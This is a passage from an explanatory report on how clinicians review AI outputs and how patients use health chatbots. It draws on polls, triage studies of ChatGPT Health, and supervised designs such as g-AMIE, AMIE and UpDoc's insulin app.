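One remedy is to have the clinician commit to a judgement before she sees the AI's. The FDA required this of radiologists who used older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. In a laboratory study, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that participants who searched an image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer targets than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

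The results with heart sounds were less encouraging. Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their overall accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The results may differ from those with images because a mark on an image shows the doctor where to look again, while the word "abnormal" gives her nothing to check. Judging first also takes time, since a doctor who decides what to tell a patient before opening the AI's draft has already done much of the work the draft was meant to save. It may be worth doing to maintain her skills, but the evidence that it catches errors is mixed.

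Planted test errors could keep reviewers alert or measure how alert they are, but the evidence that they keep reviewers alert is weak. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers, not radiologists, search images for letters and simulated tumours. Adding test images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers then found more of the real targets (a higher *d* in the formula) but also raised more false alarms (a higher *f*), so they were not clearly better at telling images with targets from images without them.

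Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents outside medicine. Right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they resolved only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but planting one error a month in a clinic probably wouldn't keep clinicians alert until the next one.

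The better reason to plant errors is to measure how many of them reviewers catch. No radiologist in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising a planted case during normal work, so the method is feasible. Evans and colleagues suggest using it for quality audits. A clinic would need to plant a fair number of errors to learn much. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The software would also have to stop every planted error before it reached a patient.

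No trial seems to have tested a cap on how many AI outputs one clinician may review. The argument for caps rests on the findings about multitasking and long shifts, and on how long review takes. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, twenty notes take an hour and a half, so a clinician given half an hour would have to skim. But a cap without extra staff makes patients wait longer, which can also harm them.

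Showing the source text next to the AI's output ought to help clinicians catch errors because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to software when its output is hard to verify. But explanations of an AI's reasoning don't reliably reduce automation bias, and sometimes they increase trust in wrong advice. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study had the patients' messages as well as the drafts, and still missed most of the errors. Highlighting the sentences in a patient's message that the draft fails to address, such as the one about dizziness, might work better, but this too needs a trial.

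Targeted review has somewhat better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second randomised trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The light could also be green for a wrong answer if the other models made the same mistake.

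A clinic could go further and have doctors read only the outputs that software flags. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the software flags 50 outputs that contain 15 of them. A doctor who catches 60% of errors and adds errors to 2% of correct outputs would fix nine errors and introduce about one, leaving about 12. If she read all 1,000 outputs, about 28 errors would remain. Reading only the flagged outputs works better because errors are common among them, and she would also have more time for each.

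Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors depends on whether they review only the cases it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their target if the AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed, the totals were 27 and 25.

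In the clinic's case, five errors would reach patients without a doctor reading them. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching human oversight to the potential harm to the patient. This is an opinion, not a trial result, but it is consistent with the clinic's numbers. Under this approach, a doctor would read every request where a mistake could be fatal, flagged or not, and a random sample of the rest.

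## What happens when patients consult AI without a clinician?

In arrangement (e), the patient asks a chatbot, and no clinician sees the question or the answer. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their health, including 29% who asked about physical health and 16% who asked about mental health. Many more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some people get AI advice without looking for it.

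In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of respondents used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

Many users stop at the AI's answer. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of those who asked about physical health did not follow up with a professional, and neither did 58% of those who asked about mental health. Some had no need to, such as someone who only wanted to know what "creatinine" means on a lab report, but the published results don't separate such questions from ones that called for a visit. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health, and more than half of those users (21% of the age group) had not followed up. In a survey of 1,250 insured adults cited by TechTarget, 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor, which is closer to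 the behaviour that worries doctors.

Speed was the most common motive in KFF's first poll, a major reason for 65% of users. Forty-one per cent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% preferred to ask in private, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Cost was a major reason for 19%. Eighteen per cent named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, as did 38% of users under 30.

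### The products and their stated purpose

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, initially with a waitlist, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance. The company says it supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July OpenAI rolled out a dedicated space for medical records in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*. KFF notes that several other technology companies have launched health tools that invite people to upload their records.

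Connecting a medical record gives the chatbot some of the information it otherwise lacks in arrangement (e), such as the dizzy man's latest kidney tests, but he gives up some privacy. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, warns that some of these tools fall outside HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. In KFF's poll, 41% of people who used AI for health had already uploaded personal medical information.

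The most quoted usage figures cover ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI says that over 230 million people ask it about health each week. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) gives a figure of 40 million daily users for ChatGPT in general. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives the same number for ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release, which is less plausible because that product had just opened with a waitlist.

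### The Oxford study: good models, poor results

Andrew Bean of Oxford University and his colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people use these models. Their randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, had 1,298 participants, who read medical scenarios and had to work out what the condition might be and what to do next, such as stay at home or go to the emergency room. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever source they normally would, such as a search engine.

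When tested alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Only 43% of participants made the right decision about what to do next, KIOS reports. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that people using an LLM did no better than the control group.

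Information can get lost in both directions between the user and the AI. The user has to decide what to mention, whereas a model tested alone gets a case in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Bean told KIOS about two participants who described the same scenario, a life-threatening condition, slightly differently. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the AI told that person to go to the emergency room. The other left that out, and the AI recommended aspirin and staying at home.

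A chatbot may reply with four possible causes and leave the user to choose among them. If the user chooses the wrong one, having the right one on the list does not help.

Doctors deal with the first problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes the models' failure to ask questions to their training to predict text, which doesn't account for missing information.

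OpenAI told KIOS that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. It told Healthcare Dive that its newer models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. Repeating the study with current models and ordinary users would show whether these changes are enough.

The participants were also not ill. Someone with a terrible headache knows how bad it is without reading about it, though fear may make them describe it less clearly. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often real patients reach the right answer. The comparison with the control group is more useful because both groups worked from the same scenarios.

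### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health itself, using written cases instead of patients. They entered the cases into its web version between 9 and 11 January 2026, and their log lists the model as gpt-5-mini. They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical situations, one with only symptoms and history and the other with measurements and test results as well. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was.

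The team then ran each of the 60 cases 16 times. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included an "anchoring" statement, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. Half of the cases had a single correct answer, with these results:

| Correct advice | ChatGPT Health agreed | Advice not urgent enough | Advice too urgent |
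|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row is the source of the headlines that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies. That figure comes from two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, with 32 responses each. ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma attack in 28 responses and the ketoacidosis in five. The replies that the team published all advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, including one that called the asthma attack "unstable".

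The team also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room all 128 times. Pooling all six conditions lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure shows how often ChatGPT Health would miss emergencies in practice, because that depends on which conditions people ask about.

The first row is also based on only four situations, including blood in the urine after exercise and rectal bleeding in a young adult. Recommending an appointment for either is defensible. But most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't have an emergency, so even mild overcaution could lead to many unnecessary appointments.

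In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers shifted with the anchoring statement, compared with 3.3% without it. This could matter for someone like the dizzy man if his family tells him not to fuss. Race, gender and trouble getting care had no statistically significant effect.

ChatGPT Health was also supposed to show a crisis-line alert to people at high risk of suicide. It did so in 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the alert appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and history, and never when it also contained test results. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts inverted relative to risk. In its reply to peer reviewers, the team called them unpredictably inconsistent, which fits the counts better.

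### How far the format decides the result

The prompts resembled an exam, with instructions to use only the information in the message and pick one of four letters, even if the chatbot would normally ask questions first. According to Pulse, OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way. One reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues noted that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911. Another pointed out that the 16 versions of a case mostly got the same answer, so the 960 responses amounted to far fewer separate tests.

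The team replied that its cases were clear and complete, so real patients' messages would probably produce at least as many errors. That is plausible where patients leave out details, but in a real conversation the chatbot can also ask for them. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis, but according to launch material quoted by one reviewer, the tool should judge "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is triage.

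Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of all 60 cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. With the original prompt, the models gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same cases. The team then rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer either freely or with a single letter. These are the results for the same four emergency cases, asthma and ketoacidosis with and without measurements:

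| System | Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated less than an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 versions | Original | Letter | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health, basic version | Original | Letter | 1 of 4 |
| Six newer models | Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Six newer models | Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Six newer models | Patient's words | Letter | 20.8% |

Every reply counted in the 50% told the patient to be seen the same day, so the figure does not clearly confirm the first result. For ketoacidosis without test results, the replies typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two LLMs graded the replies on their main recommendation and ignored the conditions attached to it. A clinician reviewed two of these replies and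 considered both appropriate and safe.

Such advice is safe only if the patient reads to the end, does the check and acts on the result. The Oxford participants' difficulties suggest that some patients may not do all three.

In every format, the models scored badly on the asthma case without measurements, which may be due to a weakness in the models or a mistake in the answer key. The patient could still speak in full sentences, and the clinician didn't agree that he had to go to the emergency room. The models also wrote new replies for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring.

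Their study also partly tests OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions. Of the free-text replies, 37% included a direct question to the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test ended before any patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient answers the most important missing experiment.

### What patients gain

Most of the evidence for benefits comes from what users and doctors report. Understanding test results is among the most common uses. In KFF's first poll, 19% of all adults had asked AI to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis. Of those who used AI for physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because a clear but wrong explanation may please a patient as much as a correct one.

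The case for using AI is stronger just before or after a visit, because a clinician can correct the errors. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard, told KIOS that these are good times to use an LLM, but he discourages using one to triage emergencies. Bobby Mukkamala told PBS as president of the AMA that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" because they have used AI.

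A clinician can correct an AI's answer only if she hears about it. Jordan Dale, the Houston physician in Benton's article, wants patients to show him their chats, partly because answers go wrong when patients leave out context, and he can see in the chat what they left out. But 39% of patients in a Zocdoc survey feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI, according to TechTarget.

AI also reaches people when clinics are closed. OpenAI says that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that in one four-week period it counted 580,000 messages from rural areas short of health care. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* cautions that the report containing these figures can be considered marketing. Message counts don't measure whether anyone got better care.

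KFF's first poll only partly supports the idea that AI mainly serves people without access to care. Uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to have used AI for mental health (30% versus 14%), but insurance made no difference for physical health, so many users could presumably have asked a doctor.

### Better than what?

Robert Wachter expects the best care to come from physicians with AI, but he also encourages patients to use these tools. He told KIOS that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Nadkarni, whose study found the missed emergencies, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that people need such tools because access to care is limited. Both compare AI with what people would do without it, which often isn't seeing a doctor.

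Whether a chatbot helps or harms patients depends on what they would have done without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a worrying symptom, that 20 of them need urgent care, and that everyone follows the advice. The chatbot misses 4 of the 20, a clinician would have missed 1, and anyone who stays at home without advice goes untreated. If all 1,000 would otherwise have seen a clinician, using the chatbot means three more missed cases. If all of them would have stayed at home, 16 people get care who would have gone without it. With these numbers, more of the 20 get care with the chatbot than without it if more than about 16% of users would otherwise have stayed at home.

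The existing polls are not enough to determine that share. The 18% who named the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason may include people who would have gone to an emergency department, and some who gave only speed as a reason may never have intended to see a clinician. The 42% who didn't follow up include people the AI rightly reassured, people it wrongly reassured, and people who had nowhere to go for care.

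For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search. In the Oxford study, which offers the most direct evidence on this comparison, participants who used an LLM did no better than a control group who used their usual sources. This is a reason to doubt that the older models improved on a search engine, but it doesn't show that chatbots are worse than one, or how either compares with having no information.

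Individual cases can't make up for the missing evidence. Campos's father recovered from his rash, and CBS News reports that a man is suing OpenAI over allegedly bad medical advice. For every public case, there may be thousands of conversations that changed nothing.

Companies could collect better data by asking a random sample of users, before the chat, what they would do if they couldn't use the AI. With the users' consent, companies could also link the conversations to later medical records. Researchers could then count the emergencies that reached care late, the unnecessary appointments, and the illnesses that the AI caught early. They could analyse the people who would have stayed at home separately from those who would have called a clinic.

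Linked records would not remove the differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't. A trial could deal with this by randomly offering people without a regular doctor either a health chatbot or good web links. Because serious misses are rare, the trial would need about 47,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one missed emergency per 1,000 people to two. Many people in the web-links group would use ChatGPT anyway, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups and increase the number of participants needed.

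## Can a clinician supervise an AI that talks to patients?

A doctor can supervise an AI that talks to patients by authorising its advice after the conversation, as with Google's g-AMIE, by watching the conversation live, as in the Boston study of AMIE, or by setting the rules for its decisions in advance, as with UpDoc's diabetes app. All three designs have worked roughly as intended so far, but the evidence comes from actors playing patients, 100 carefully selected patients, and a small trial of an older tool. The designs differ most in which of the AI's outputs reach patients without review and in how much of a doctor's time they take.

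### How g-AMIE holds back its advice

g-AMIE divides its work among three programs, or agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It first asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart. For example, it might ask the man with dizziness whether it comes on when he stands, which could point to his tablets, or with a fluttering in his chest, which could point to his heart. It then summarises what he has said, invites corrections and questions, and tells him that a doctor will receive the transcript.

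The dialogue agent forms a diagnosis during the interview but must not reveal it. Worried patients often ask for it, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. The guardrail agent therefore screens each reply and has up to three attempts to remove any individualised medical advice. Its instructions define such advice in detail and give many examples. When an actor asked whether a symptom could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

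Read literally, the same rule would stop the AI from telling a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. A clinic using this design would need an exception for emergencies.

The third agent writes a clinical note in four standard parts: what the patient reports, any measurements or examination findings, the assessment, and the plan. The overseeing doctor reviews this note, the transcript and a draft message on a screen that Google designed with help from ten outpatient physicians.

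### Sixty simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested this design with 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient in three text conversations, one each with g-AMIE, a primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (a clinician who usually works with some physician oversight). Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold individualised advice, and wrote their own notes and draft messages. A more experienced physician reviewed each case without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Independent physicians then rated the interview, the documents and the reviewer's decision.

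| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the whole consultation poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

In six of the 60 cases, the rater thought g-AMIE might have given advice, but in no case did the rater think it definitely had. What counts as advice is unclear. For example, g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations, their agreement on what counted as advice was 80%. Only one rater judged each conversation in the main study, so the 90.0% figure might have been different with other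 raters.

An AI program marked the diagnoses against the answer key, but the physicians' own ratings also favoured g-AMIE. g-AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of cases. Its plans covered an average of only 38.5% of the next steps in the answer key, though the two groups of clinicians covered fewer (32.9% and 34.1%).

### Why the clinicians were at a disadvantage

The study doesn't show that g-AMIE would outperform these clinicians in an ordinary clinic. Vedadi and colleagues designed the task around what an AI does well, and acknowledge that they probably underestimated the clinicians' abilities. Medical students often learn to connect each question to a possible diagnosis, and practising doctors usually discuss the diagnosis with the patient. The clinicians in this study had to withhold the diagnosis during a typed conversation, and had no training in working this way.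 They also had no equivalent of the separate program that checked g-AMIE's responses for slips.

One physician broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because it was important to adjust her dose. This counted as a failure in the study, though it could be good care in an ordinary consultation. The physicians had also practiced for a median of 4.5 years, compared with 8 for the nurse practitioners and 6 for the physician assistants.

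The study had no comparison group of doctors who saw the patients in the usual way and advised them directly, so it can't show whether g-AMIE with an overseeing doctor gives better care than the doctor would alone. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and has an interest in the result.

### What the overseeing doctors changed

The overseeing doctors' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. The same doctors improved the physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. The review formula would predict this pattern if g-AMIE's drafts were better. But weak drafts also have more room to improve, so the difference may be poor evidence of how doctors treat an AI's work.

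Part of the apparent harm may come from the scoring. Doctors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the list of diagnoses. A rater could give the shorter version a lower mark even though the patient lost nothing.

Some edits were clearly useful. Doctors consistently corrected false details, and their changes improved the recommendations for follow-up. They also added tests and sent some patients for more urgent care. The notes were not fully reliable. One left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could catch that only by taking the time to read the transcript alongside the note.

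The raters considered the doctors' final decisions appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought the doctor had too little information. Doctors could not quickly ask the patient another question, because their only alternative to sending the message was a full follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care. Training and a button for asking a short question might improve their decisions, but the study did not test either.

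### A physician watching every conversation

Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues tested a version of AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, so seven trained physicians took turns watching live, ready to stop a conversation on any of four preset grounds.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they did speak to patients about three of them. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. If a doctor had reviewed the first two of these three conversations only the next day, the patients would have gone without that help overnight.

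Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of conversations that should be stopped could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 such conversations a month could expect about 30 that a supervisor should stop. The team also switched to a faster model after 50 conversations because replies were too slow. Since each model handled only 50 conversations, the rate for either one could be as high as nearly 6%.

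The study also excluded many of the patients for whom supervision matters most. Clinic staff had already sent away anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone whose main language was not English. Participants had to have a single main complaint, an account on the clinic's patient portal, and a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They also knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

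None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in a real patient. The screening also missed two people who wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, because the reason recorded for their appointment did not mention it. The concern emerged only after they had started a conversation. A clinic that excludes patients by the reason they give when booking will sometimes miss such patients too.

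### How good AMIE's suggestions were

Ninety-eight of the 100 patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed their records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list contained this diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%.

The 90% figure counts lists of up to seven possible diagnoses, so it shows that AMIE usually gave the doctor a useful starting point, not that it could have made the diagnosis itself. In 52 cases, AMIE's list was scored against a final diagnosis that a clinician had made without a confirming test, and the clinician may have read the list before the visit. If the list influenced the diagnosis, AMIE would appear more accurate than it was.

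Physicians who did not know who had written each plan found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in appropriateness or safety. The lists of diagnoses were also of similar quality. But the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians could examine patients and read both their medical records and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the conversation. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE's plans cost more because it had less information and so had to keep more possibilities open. With 98 patients, the study was too small to establish that the two were equally safe.

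The study was also single-arm, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or healthier patients. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 75% of their survey responses, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. But in 16 of the 60 completed surveys, the clinician hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. For those patients, the physician watching live was the only clinician who had checked the conversation before the appointment. Like the g-AMIE study, this one had funding from Alphabet.

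### UpDoc: the doctor sets the rules first

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin usually need several dose changes before their blood sugar reaches its target. These changes often wait for clinic visits three to six months apart. UpDoc's app changes the dose between visits, under a plan that a clinician has set for the patient.

The FDA (2025) cleared the app on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes, by prescription only. According to the agency's published summary, the clinician chooses:

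- the type of insulin, with a starting dose and a maximum;
- the blood sugar target;
- the rule for changing the dose;
- the response to low or high readings and to related symptoms.

The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, it may not change the dose by more than 20% at a time. It can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can lower it daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

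The software doesn't try to diagnose symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose. For any other symptom, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It would stop adjusting insulin for a patient who reported a rash the plan didn't cover, even if the rash turned out to be harmless.

### The language model's part in UpDoc

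The FDA summary describes a conversational agent but does not mention an LLM. UpDoc (2026) states in a press release that the app uses one. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, infers from the public documents and a patent that the conversation produces structured data, such as a blood sugar value, which the fixed dosing rules then use.

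This division prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but correctly applied rules can still produce the wrong dose if a patient says "seventy" and the software records 170. The 20% limit reduces the harm from one such mistake, but it applies to each change separately. If the error kept recurring, four increases of 20% would raise a dose of 20 units to about 41, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. The safety lock also depends on the software recognising a symptom in what the patient says.

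The app can use a connected glucose meter, which avoids the risk of misheard readings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also limits how UpDoc may change the product without a new clearance. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same data and plan always produce the same dose.

### The trial behind UpDoc

According to the FDA summary, "no clinical testing was performed" for UpDoc's clearance. The agency compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator already on the market, and reviewed tests of UpDoc's software, security and ease of use. The clearance therefore doesn't show that patients using UpDoc control their diabetes better.

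The closest evidence is an earlier trial, *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Nayak and Vakili led it at Stanford before founding UpDoc, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. The trial randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker. Patients in the voice group told the assistant their blood sugar and insulin use every day for eight weeks. A clinician had chosen each patient's dosing protocol, and fixed rules calculated the doses. The assistant did not use an LLM.

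| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Blood sugar at target at the end | 13 of 16 patients | 4 of 16 patients |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin adherence | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

Neither group had a severe episode of low or high blood sugar. The differences are large, but patients in usual care averaged only 1.3 diabetes visits during the trial, so they had few opportunities for a dose change. A nurse or pharmacist who phoned them every week might have achieved similar results. The adherence figures come from patients' own logs, so part of the gap may reflect forgotten entries instead of missed insulin. Sixteen patients per group is also too few to reveal rare but dangerous dosing errors.

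The trial supports frequent dose changes under rules that a clinician has approved. It provides less evidence about UpDoc's language model, which has to interpret freer conversation than the smart speaker's daily check-ins. Researchers could test the model by comparing what patients said with what the software recorded and counting how often it missed a symptom.

### What supervision costs, and whether it can scale

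| | g-AMIE | AMIE in Boston | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinician controls | All individualised advice | Whether the conversation continues, and any corrections | The dosing rules, limits and responses to symptoms |
| What reaches the patient without prior review | Questions and general remarks | Every reply, including possible diagnoses | Each new dose and safety instruction |
| What takes the clinician's time | Reviewing every case | Watching every conversation | Setting up the plan and handling exceptions |
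| Main evidence | 60 simulated cases | 100 patients, no comparison group | A 32-patient trial of an earlier tool without an LLM |

Live supervision is the hardest to expand. The Boston supervisors mostly watched, but each conversation still took up a physician's time, and the patient then needed a separate appointment. Supervisors also had to help some patients log in and share their screens. Older patients often needed longer conversations, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines to list. Live supervision makes sense as a safety test before a clinic tries lighter supervision, but it can't relieve a shortage of doctors.

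Vedadi and colleagues describe a less demanding version that already exists. A general practitioner must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health, within 15 minutes, and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. This may let one doctor cover several patients at once, but a doctor must still be available whenever patients use the chatbot, and a patient could act on a bad reply before the doctor reads it.

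g-AMIE lets the doctor review cases when it suits her. Its reviews took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take about 12, so a doctor could handle five cases an hour instead of three. In the simulation, doctors chose a follow-up consultation for 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases. If each of those also took 20 minutes, the average would rise to about 13 minutes and the saving would fall to a third. With follow-ups in 40% of cases, there would be no saving at all.

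Real patients may need more follow-ups than the actors did. A doctor who reads about dizziness may want to examine the man, which she can't do from a transcript. The 40% figure also comes from comparing two separate studies of typed consultations, and a spoken visit may be quicker than a typed one. Doctors found the reviews demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

UpDoc is the most likely to scale, because the clinician approves a set of rules instead of each dose. In the Stanford trial, the 16 patients with the voice assistant checked in about 800 times in total and received about 117 automatic dose changes. Clinicians adjusted the protocols for only four of these patients, once each. The assistant did not reduce visits, which averaged 1.3 in both groups, but it gave patients more frequent treatment for about the same amount of clinic time.

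UpDoc's savings will depend on how often the system locks or asks for a review. If it locks every time a patient reports a headache, clinicians could spend much of their day reassuring patients and restarting the software. UpDoc announced initial deployments at four health systems in June 2026, which could show how many patients one clinician can supervise.

The design suits decisions that depend on a few measurements and already have well-tested rules. Nayak and colleagues suggest high blood pressure and heart failure as further uses. For the man with dizziness, a doctor could set rules for adjusting his tablets based on home blood pressure readings, with a lock triggered by any new symptom. The lock would stop the software from renewing a dose that might be making him dizzy, but finding the cause would still take a doctor, or an interview like g-AMIE's that a doctor reviews the same day.

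## When may AI act before a clinician has looked?

UpDoc's app changes insulin doses by itself, but only within limits a doctor has set for the patient. Other software makes the whole decision, and no clinician sets rules for the individual patient or checks the result first. In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

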